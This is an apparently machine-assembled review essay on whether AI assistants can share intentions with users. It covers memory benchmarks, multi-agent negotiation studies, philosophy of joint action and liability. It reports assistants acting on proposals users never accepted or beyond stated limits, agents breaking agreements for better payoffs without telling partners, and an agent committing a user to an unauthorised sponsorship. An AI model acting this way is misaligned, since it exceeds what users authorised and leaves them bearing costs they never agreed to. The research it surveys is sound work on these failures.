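| Toss a coin each time | Right half the time | Right half the time | 0.25 |
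| Act only on accepted proposals | Right | Right | 1 |

Most personal assistants use a *memory system*, which writes short notes after each conversation and retrieves a few of them when a new request arrives, instead of rereading the full history. Chen and colleagues tested four models with four memory systems, with the full history, and with no history. Sensitivity ranged from 0.00 to 0.23, so no combination did better than a coin toss. Yet two of the memory systems scored about 0.75 on existing tests of how well they track users' changing preferences and circumstances.

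The assistants were also poor at respecting limits. One user accepted a proposal to turn on video, but "for calls with Leah only". Given the full history, all four models correctly arranged a video call with Leah, but three also arranged one with Priya, the user's editor. Paired scores for respecting limits, calculated as before, ranged from 0.00 to 0.43.

### How a proposal becomes a fact about the user

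The mistakes arose at different stages. In one case, the assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors, and the user asked instead when their passport expired. The memory system recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks", and all four models relied on that record when buying the next audiobook. Another memory system kept the original exchanges but failed to retrieve the replies, because a short "yes" or a change of subject contains few words that match a later request.

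Even models with the full history made mistakes. When one assistant proposed sending market reports to clients without approval, the user ignored the proposal and asked about a basketball game. Later the user mentioned that a report was ready, and all four models sent it. In 71 per cent of the errors made with the full history, a separate check could determine from the text whether the user had agreed.

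Remembering more can therefore make an assistant worse. With one memory system, Qwen3.8-Flash carried out 26 per cent of the proposals the user had ignored. This rose to 53 per cent when Chen and colleagues added the assistant's past proposals to the memory without the user's responses, and fell to 29 per cent when they added the responses too.

They also examined what two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, wrote in their own memories. Of the ignored proposals that these agents kept, they stored 86 to 100 per cent as confirmed information or facts about the user. The agents didn't keep every ignored proposal, so the share of all ignored proposals that became false records was lower, between about a fifth and two thirds depending on the agent and model. Every later conversation starts from this false common ground, in which the assistant's own idea appears as the user's wish.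 Percolation in Wilks and Bien's design similarly lost the source of a belief, though there a user's opinion became the system's own.

Labelling each proposal as accepted or not helped much more than having the model reason at length before acting. The table gives DeepSeek-Flash's sensitivity.

| What the model received | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 0.06 | 0.16 |
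| Only the assistant's proposals | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| The proposals, labelled as accepted or not | 0.43 | 0.73 |

A label helps only if the model uses it. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite stayed near zero even with labels, and *HabitusMem* (2026) likewise found that explicitly recording a constraint doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it.

The models in these tests were mostly small, fast versions, including GPT-5.4-mini, so the scores don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would behave. Larger models also make the same kind of mistake when they write memories. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with seven sets of instructions for writing memories. Each model read pairs of histories containing the same claim, which came from the user in one history and from a document, a tool or the assistant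 in the other.

In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model recorded some claims from other sources as more authoritative than they were, for example by storing an assistant's suggestion as the user's decision. The remaining combination avoided this mistake only because it stored none of those claims. GPT-5.5 made the mistake with 5 per cent of the claims and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 30 per cent. GPT-5.5 had the lower rate largely because it stored few such claims, and it overstated the authority of nearly half of those it stored.

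The remedy was again to record the source. In a complete system that wrote memories and later acted on them, labels showing each claim's authority cut unauthorised actions from 16.9 per cent to zero. The system completed about 40 per cent of the authorised tasks with or without the labels, so the reduction didn't come from doing less authorised work.

### A ledger of agreements

Chen and colleagues also designed an addition to existing assistants, the *Grounding Layer*, which requires no retraining. After each conversation, a language model updates a ledger of arrangements. The entry for the assistant's proposal to Ana would look roughly like this:

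| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Arrangement | Book the next train whenever the operator cancels one |
| Proposer | The assistant |
| Status | Pending |
| Scope | None stated |
| Evidence | Ana replied, "Can you send my slides to Leeds?" |

Traum's railway system kept proposals and shared plans in separate stores for the same reason. The Grounding Layer adds a check before consequential actions, such as purchases. The model finds the relevant ledger entry, and fixed rules determine what the assistant may do. It may go ahead if the user has confirmed the arrangement, but must ask if the entry is pending or the user rejected the proposal. It must follow the latest version of a revised arrangement and apply a limited arrangement only within its limits. If the rules allow the action, the system also searches the original conversations for anything the ledger missed.

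The addition raised sensitivity in all ten tested combinations of model and memory. With one memory system, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 0.21 to 0.51, and its rate of unauthorised actions fell from 44 to 8 per cent. But final sensitivity scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.56, so the assistants still mishandled roughly half of the pairs.

Some of the gain came from checking rather than from the ledger. Using one memory system, the researchers removed the ledger but kept the rules and the access to old conversations. DeepSeek scored 0.27 without the ledger and 0.44 with it. Qwen scored 0.36 and 0.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The check can also let mistakes through, because it depends on the model to find the right entry and the action goes ahead if the check itself breaks down.

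A harder problem is that people rarely say yes. Chen and colleagues found 395 proposals by assistants in a sample of real chatbot conversations. Users explicitly accepted 7 per cent without limits, ignored 24 per cent, and responded to 41 per cent by carrying on with the proposed activity without saying they agreed. For instance, an assistant might offer to register a user for an in-person session and to do the same in future. If the user replies "Email me the schedule and the address", they have probably accepted this registration but not the standing arrangement.

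In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek acted without asking in 31 per cent of cases after such replies, 31 per cent after the user ignored the proposal, and 43 per cent after explicit agreement. A ledger with one status for each proposal doesn't fully solve this, because the assistant has to separate the part the user accepted from the part still open. If the assistant proposes the 8:40 train and Ana then asks for a taxi to Northgate, the assistant can book the train but shouldn't infer a policy for every future cancellation.

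Asking isn't always the best response either. Human judges agreed with the actions the benchmark marks as correct in 88 per cent of cases, and most of the disagreements were about assistants that acted but told the user what they had assumed. If such actions count as correct, the sensitivity of Hermes with Qwen rises from 0.21 to 0.37. When a train is filling up and the ticket is refundable, Ana might well prefer an assistant that buys the ticket and tells her what it assumed to one that asks a question she doesn't see until the evening.

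### When two models make a plan

An assistant may also need to reach agreements with other programs, such as a colleague's assistant. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, studied this with a game in which two models buy resources from a common supply. Each has private projects, such as one that turns three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. They exchange up to five messages each and then buy separately. If their combined orders for a resource exceed the supply, neither gets anything. They play four rounds.

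The researchers tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, using only games that all three could solve alone when they knew both sides' projects. When each model played a copy of itself, the pairs found the best joint allocation in 70 per cent of rounds if their goals were fully compatible, and in 33 per cent if their goals conflicted most. Without messages, these figures were 40 and 7.5 per cent, so talking helped a lot, but the pairs still did worse than a single model that knew both sides' projects.

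*When Plans Collide*, a 2026 conference paper on the same kind of game, uses Bratman's theory to divide joint planning into three stages, in which the partners learn what they need to know about each other, commit to a joint plan, and carry out their own parts. Pairs failed at every stage. They disclosed too little, settled on proposals made with little information, and abandoned plans they had agreed on. The table compares the failures that Yao and colleagues measured with the earlier accounts of acting together.

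| Failure | How often | What it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Both ask for equal amounts, and the result is not the best | 6.1% of rounds | Mutual responsiveness; the sub-plans do mesh |
| One follows the other's opening proposal exactly | 20.4% of such proposals in first rounds | Acceptance, because it comes before the partner can judge the proposal |
| They repeat a poor allocation that they could improve | 29.2% of rounds after such an allocation | Mutual responsiveness, because neither reopens the plan |
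| They order more than the supply | 15.7% of rounds | Meshing sub-plans |
| One abandons an agreement | 17.1% of rounds | The duty to inform, and often meshing too |
| One loses its record of earlier rounds | In games designed to cause this | Acceptance, because only one partner still knows what they agreed |

Losing the record reduced the rate of best allocations by 6 to 8 percentage points for two of the models, but not for Claude. For Qwen, the loss sometimes helped, because a partner without the record of a poor agreement had to negotiate again.

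Abandoned agreements are the clearest failure of commitment. Some models proposed a division and then ignored it when working out their purchases. Others got their partner's consent, then found an option that paid them more and took it. On Cohen and Levesque's account, a better deal for oneself isn't grounds for dropping a joint goal. These models also didn't tell their partners, who still bought their agreed share.

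Giving the models more information didn't fix this. In 120 games, the researchers showed GPT-5 mini and Qwen each other's projects from the start. Excess orders fell from 12.3 to 8.1 per cent of rounds, and wasteful equal splits nearly disappeared. But the models abandoned agreements almost as often as before (13.8 per cent, down from 14.8). They repeated poor allocations twice as often and found the best allocation no more often.

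The figures for abandoned agreements come from another language model's judgments of the conversations, which matched human judgments only moderately well. Yao and colleagues also can't fully tell whether a model forgot an agreement or decided to break it. They tested no human pairs, so the results don't show that people would do better.

Some models negotiated better than people in *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which used exercises from a business-school negotiation course. In a job negotiation where both sides could gain by trading concessions, pairs of students achieved an average joint gain of 0.874 on a normalised scale, and GPT-5 negotiating with itself achieved 0.960. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.800, significantly below the students. When the researchers had it track the other side's preferences and plan each round, it scored 0.903, while GPT-5 improved only slightly with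 the same changes. An explicit partner model was thus most useful to models that negotiated less well without one. But the test measured only the value of the final contract. Nobody had to carry the contract out, and many agreements in the resource game failed at that stage.

### Half a maze each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, removed the conflict of interest. They gave two copies of a model the same small maze, hiding different cells from each so that together they could see all of it. The two copies had to agree on every move. For comparison, one model received both partial maps and worked alone. Almost all of the 32 models tested did worse in pairs than alone, and small models trained to imitate larger ones often did much worse.

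One pair failed because the first model gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the mismatch went undetected. Both models could accept a move to (2,1) but interpret it as different cells. This misunderstanding looks like acceptance, but leaves the partners with sub-plans that don't mesh. Describing the move as "down from the start" would have exposed the problem, whereas repeating the coordinates would not.

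The opening message strongly affected how well the models did. OpenAI's o3 typically began by stating its coordinate system and asking about the cells it couldn't see, whereas the weaker GPT-4.1-mini just suggested a move. When the two played together, they scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did, where 1 means reaching the goal. This was partly because o3 tended to copy its partner's looser style. Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini also did substantially better when o3 wrote the opening message and they finished the game by themselves. A designer could apply this with little effort by having an assistant settle dates, time zones and station names before it discusses a plan.

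The gap also appears in programming, where agents have to act on what they tell each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same software. The features were compatible but usually required changes to the same code. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features. Messages between the two agents reduced direct clashes in the code but didn't raise the success rate.

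Some agents overwrote a partner's changes because they believed the two versions would combine cleanly, so their sub-plans failed to mesh. Others broke explicit promises, left direct questions unanswered, or sent warnings too late for the partner to use. Cohen and Levesque's duty to inform has no deadline, so a warning can satisfy it even if it arrives after the partner has finished its work.

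## Whether a machine can be a party to a shared intention

Agents that break promises or send warnings too late are poor partners, but people do the same and still share intentions. Whether a machine can share an intention is separate from both how well it cooperates and whether it can *represent* a shared intention.

A detective who reads the messages in which two burglars plan a break-in can work out what each burglar intends, how their sub-plans fit together and what each expects of the other. The detective then has a complete model of the burglars' shared intention but does not share it. An assistant could likewise represent everything that Bratman's conditions require of Ana without intending anything itself.

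A language model differs from the detective because its representations also shape what it writes. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model can infer the goals and beliefs of a text's likely author, and that these representations can influence its output much as a person's intentions influence what they say. But a novelist's idea of what a burglar wants also shapes the burglar's lines, even though the novelist doesn't intend to break into a house. To tell whether the assistant intends to get Ana to Leeds, or only writes as an assistant with that intention would, we need to know what intending requires.

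### The case against

Several writers deny that present systems can share intentions with people. Their arguments have roughly the same form:

1. Two parties share an intention only if each intends that they act together.
2. Intending this takes more than behaving as if one did.
3. Present AI systems lack whatever more it takes.
4. So when a person seems to share an intention with such a system, only the person has one.

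They disagree about what is missing. In *Acting with AI*, a proposal about legal liability, Yiheng Yao (2026) argues that it is mainly commitment. Yao writes that current systems don't form "we-intentions", have no normative commitments and can't take part in genuine common knowledge. But they adjust to feedback, break a user's goal into steps and keep track of it over many turns. In Yao's view, this creates a "functional illusion" of shared activity, in which the user believes there is a shared plan while the system carries out a computation that may or may not serve the user's goals.

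Yao supports the claim about current systems with little more than a reference to a 2004 article, which long predates them. Yao also treats five conditions adapted from Bratman as necessary for joint action, whereas Bratman came to claim only that his conditions were sufficient. This matters little for the legal proposal, which uses the conditions to identify where cooperation failed. But a machine's failure to meet sufficient conditions doesn't prove that it can't share an intention.

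In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2025) gives a fuller argument based on answerability to norms. A system is *norm-sensitive* if it follows norms and adjusts when someone points out a violation. It is *norm-responsible* if it also recognises the norms as binding on itself and treats its statements as commitments that others can hold it to. If a language model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and a user corrects it, the model apologises and changes its answer to Canberra, but in a new conversation it may say Sydney again. Leighton concludes that the model adjusted to the text of the conversation without committing itself to anything. On this view, adding a memory wouldn't help, because a system can retrieve an earlier statement without being under any pressure to defend, revise or retract it.

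Leighton is writing about whether models take part in language, but an agreement about a train involves the same kind of commitment. The Canberra example is weaker than it looks, because a person who forgets a correction overnight had still accepted it. Leighton could reply that the person, once reminded, would recognise the mistake as their own, and that models have no such relation to what they say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* complicates this reply. In that study, models could sometimes notice and name a concept that researchers had inserted into their activations, and could to some extent recall their earlier internal states. However, noticing an inserted concept is much less than recognising a promise as one's own.

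*Conceptualizing Agency* (Zhang and Varshney, 2025) argues that a party to a shared intention must be conscious. In its example, a playwright and an actor create a play together. The actor may not understand every scene, but she can rely on the playwright to know what they are doing and why. The two are also aware of each other as conscious partners, which the philosopher Sebastian Rödl considers essential to joint action. If the playwright replaces the actor with a program that recites the lines, the performance may be good, but he no longer has a partner who understands what he is trying to do.

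Zhang and Varshney assume, without arguing for it, that the program isn't conscious. Without that assumption, part of their account could fairly easily include machines. They borrow Ben Laurence's idea that only some members of a group need to know what the group is doing, as long as the others can defer to them and the group's purpose explains what everyone does. Ana knows what she and the assistant are doing, and her trip explains why it booked the 8:40. Zhang and Varshney deny that a program can really defer to anyone, again on the grounds that it isn't conscious.

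*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argues that a language model isn't an autonomous agent because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. The paper calls it "a library-that-talks", although it accepts that people can have genuine conversational experiences with one. But where a goal comes from seems to matter less for sharing an intention than for autonomy. A human secretary may adopt the goal of getting Ana to Leeds only because she asks, and can still intend that the two of them get her there. The objection keeps some force, though, because the secretary has other goals, such as keeping his job, that explain why he adopts hers, and the assistant may have nothing comparable.

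*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. This is more cautious than saying they lack it, and is about as much as these arguments support. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disputes about such systems to deep disagreements about language and cognition, which further experiments may not settle.

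### One-sided sharing

If the negative argument succeeds, Ana intends that she and the assistant get her to Leeds, and wrongly believes that it intends the same. In Cohen and Levesque's notation, with *p* now standing for "Ana takes the 8:40", (BEL a (JPG s a p q)) is true but (JPG s a p q) is false. The victim of a swindler who pretends to go along with a business plan also has a one-sided intention. That case differs because the swindler is hiding a different intention, and the assistant, on this view, has none to hide.

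Ana can still learn from such a partner. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom communication succeeds through the receiver's interpretation, whatever the sender had in mind. So Ana can learn from a message that the 8:40 leaves from Northgate even if the assistant meant nothing by it, but her interpretation can't make the assistant answerable for keeping to the plan.

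However, the user may know how the assistant works and rely on it as she relies on an alarm clock. Yao reviews *automation bias*, the tendency to trust automated advice too readily, to support the claim that users treat such systems as genuine partners. But people can trust a machine too much without thinking that it intends anything.

### Signs of intention

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the everyday sense. They think this requires both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act, and they find strong evidence of the representations. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a description of the board. Probes could then classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty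 from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

The evidence about action is less clear. A programming agent breaks a goal into steps, writes out a plan, tests the result and tries something else when a step fails. It is natural to explain this by the agent's beliefs about the code and its intentions. According to *interpretationism*, an agent has beliefs and intentions if they best explain its behaviour. But the user sets the agent's goals, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and training may produce disconnected tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein worry most that a slight change in wording can make a model behave very differently.

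They suggest two possible replies but leave the question open. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another to write a poem. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour. Their point about blank slates doesn't apply to assistants that keep memories between sessions, although those memories are often wrong about what the user agreed to.

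The philosopher Iwan Williams lists five marks of an intention, drawing partly on Bratman, and assesses how well the representations researchers have found in language models fit them (AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *Iwan Williams* episode).

| Mark | In Ana's case | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Directs action instead of describing the world | Her intention gets her to the station | Some evidence, but it depends on what counts as a function |
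| Can concern the near or distant future | She forms it days ahead | Fairly good |
| Can be more or less specific | "Go to Leeds" or "take the 8:40" | Fairly good |
| Settles on one option and resists reconsideration | She stops comparing trains | Weakest |
| Constrains further plans | She looks for a taxi and declines a phone call | Fairly good |

Some of the evidence comes from *function vectors*, patterns of activation that make a model perform a particular kind of task. When researchers insert the pattern for finding opposites while a model is processing "common", the model produces "rare". Other evidence comes from Anthropic's research on how Claude writes rhymes. Given a line about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, Claude activates a representation of "rabbit" before it begins the next line. This representation influences both the line's last word and the words leading up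 to it. *What's the Plan?* (Maar et al., 2026) found similar planning in models with as few as a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

But Claude also activates representations of other possible rhymes, such as "habit", and these influence its output too. Williams therefore thinks the model leans towards certain outcomes without committing to one.

Activations may be the wrong place to look for commitment, though. Once the model has written "rabbit", whatever it writes next has to fit that word. An assistant that has written "book the 8:40" in its plan will normally act on that plan, whatever alternatives were active when it wrote it. If there is a commitment here, it belongs to the whole system, including the written plan. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* (2026) similarly challenges identifying intentions from internal representations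 alone.

### Is doing the job enough?

Bratman allows that different arrangements might play the role of a shared intention. One could therefore hold that Ana and the assistant share an intention if the assistant persists with the plan, fits its sub-plans to hers and responds to what she does, whether or not it is conscious. Cohen and Levesque also do not mention consciousness in their definitions. Yan (2025), in *From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate*, argues more cautiously that an AI in education may never be an authentic partner with experiences of its own, but that designers can still make it an effective *functional* collaborator.

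Persistence, meshing and responsiveness aren't quite enough for a shared intention, because a satellite navigation device seems to have all three. It keeps to the destination, suggests turns that fit the driver's route, and reroutes when the driver misses a turn. Few people would say that the device and the driver intend to reach Leeds together. A defender of the functional view could reply that a partner must also represent the other's intentions, negotiate the details and help with the other's part. Ana's assistant can do some of this, so it comes closer than the device. Whether it comes close enough depends on how reliably it does these things, and the results of tests on how assistants handle agreements are not encouraging.

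### Three ideas of what is shared

The answer also depends on what kind of thing a shared intention is. Butterfill distinguishes three strategies for explaining it. On the *plural* strategy, two people have a single intention between them, as when twins intend to win a three-legged race. On the *aggregate* strategy, they are parts of a further subject, which has the intention. Butterfill compares this subject to a barrier formed by protesters, which consists only of them but can survive when one leaves and another steps in. On the *reductive* strategy, which Bratman follows, there are only individuals with ordinary attitudes.

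| Strategy | What the assistant would have to be | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | Joint subject, with Ana, of one intention | Leading versions require a rich shared mental life |
| Aggregate | A subject that is also part of a larger one | Its preferences may not be stable enough |
| Reductive | On most versions, an agent with its own intention that they act | Theorists disagree about which attitudes are needed |

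Machines probably qualify most easily under the aggregate strategy. One version uses decision theory, which applies to anything whose choices fit a certain pattern, including bacteria and companies. Suppose Ana and the assistant both take "the two of us" to prefer punctuality to saving money. Each ranks the combinations of actions they could take and does their own part of the best one, so the assistant books the 8:40 and Ana goes to Northgate. Neither has to be conscious for this to work. But if the assistant's preferences changed whenever Ana rephrased a request, it would be hard to treat the assistant as a subject.

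The reductive strategy gives no single answer to whether a machine can be a party to a shared intention. Butterfill lists six features that its followers could disagree about, including common knowledge, a disposition to help, and a matching intention in each partner. If a theory can either require or not require each feature, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible theories. Some of these reject the first premise of the negative argument, that each party must intend that they act together.

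Butterfill argues that we need all three strategies because people can live by any of them. Two friends could write down Bratman's conditions and make sure they met them. Even if they wrongly believed they were a plural subject, acting on that belief could make it real enough to affect what they did. Butterfill contrasts people with dough, which we can predict and influence but which has no view of itself. An assistant could also check its conduct against a written list of conditions. Leighton would presumably consider it more like dough than like a person, because it wouldn't regard the conditions as binding. A functionalist would ask only whether the list had the right effect on the assistant's conduct.

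### A plan that exists only in the conversation

Suppose that on Monday Ana and the assistant choose the 8:40 train for Thursday, and the assistant promises to tell her if the operator cancels it. The assistant has no memory beyond the conversation, so it loses the plan when she closes the window that evening.

On Leighton's view, the assistant never had a commitment, only text that influenced its replies. If each session is a separate agent, the one Ana talked to on Monday may have intended to help her, but the one she talks to on Thursday has never agreed to anything. A functionalist could say that the assistant did have the intention for a while, just as a person who agreed on Monday and forgot by Thursday would have.

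But the person forgets by accident, whereas this assistant was bound to lose the plan when the conversation ended. Ana's intention then continues without the assistant's, so the two don't depend on each other as Bratman's 2014 conditions require. Under Cohen and Levesque's stricter definition, they never had a joint persistent goal, even on Monday, because the assistant was going to drop the goal without telling her.

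A designer could store the agreement outside the conversation, in a ledger like the one Chen and colleagues built. If the assistant also watched for cancellations and checked the ledger, the plan would last and would control what the assistant did on Thursday. On a functional view, this would make the assistant a much better candidate for being a party to a shared intention. Leighton would still call it retrieval without ownership, though that disagreement wouldn't affect whether Ana got her warning.

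### Relying on an agreement that the system has dropped

Now suppose that the assistant has a memory, but its summary of Monday's conversation omitted the promise. On Thursday Ana waits at Northgate for a train that the operator has cancelled, trusting that she would have heard about it. On Gilbert's view, the assistant would have wronged her, but only if a machine can enter a joint commitment, though her loss is the same whether or not it can.

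Leighton assigns the responsibility to people. Developers are responsible for how they train a system and what they disclose about its limits, deployers for its safeguards, and users for how far they rely on it. Yao proposes dividing liability by finding the step where the system departed from what the user authorised.

Yao's main example is a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. A man asked an AI agent to arrange a talk, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the goal but not the sponsorship. Yao argues that the developer or deployer may be liable if they let the agent make such commitments without a spending limit or a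 request for confirmation. The man would share the blame if he had knowingly given it blanket authority to sign contracts.

Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard. A system would have to ask before taking high-risk actions, show how certain it was and where its information came from, and check periodically that it was still pursuing the user's goals. Its developer or deployer would have to keep a log that nobody could secretly alter. In Ana's case, the log would contain both the promise and the summary that omitted it, which would suggest that whoever designed or ran the memory was responsible. If the assistant had clearly warned her that it might not remember promises, she would bear more of the responsibility. The company that keeps the log is also the likely defendant, so Yao wants courts to count missing or selective records against it. Yao wrote the proposal for American law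 and acknowledges that nobody has tested it against court judgments.

Even if an assistant had intentions, the companies that build and run it wouldn't be excused for that reason alone. Employees have intentions, and their employers can still be liable for what they do at work. California already prevents those who develop, modify or use an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a complete defence.

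A machine's intentions might also matter for its moral status. Goldstein and Levinstein note that, on one important view, whether something can be harmed depends on whether it has desires that can be satisfied. If language models had desires, people might therefore be able to wrong them. They add that being open to harm may also require consciousness, so a machine could perhaps share a plan with Ana and still not be harmed if the plan failed.
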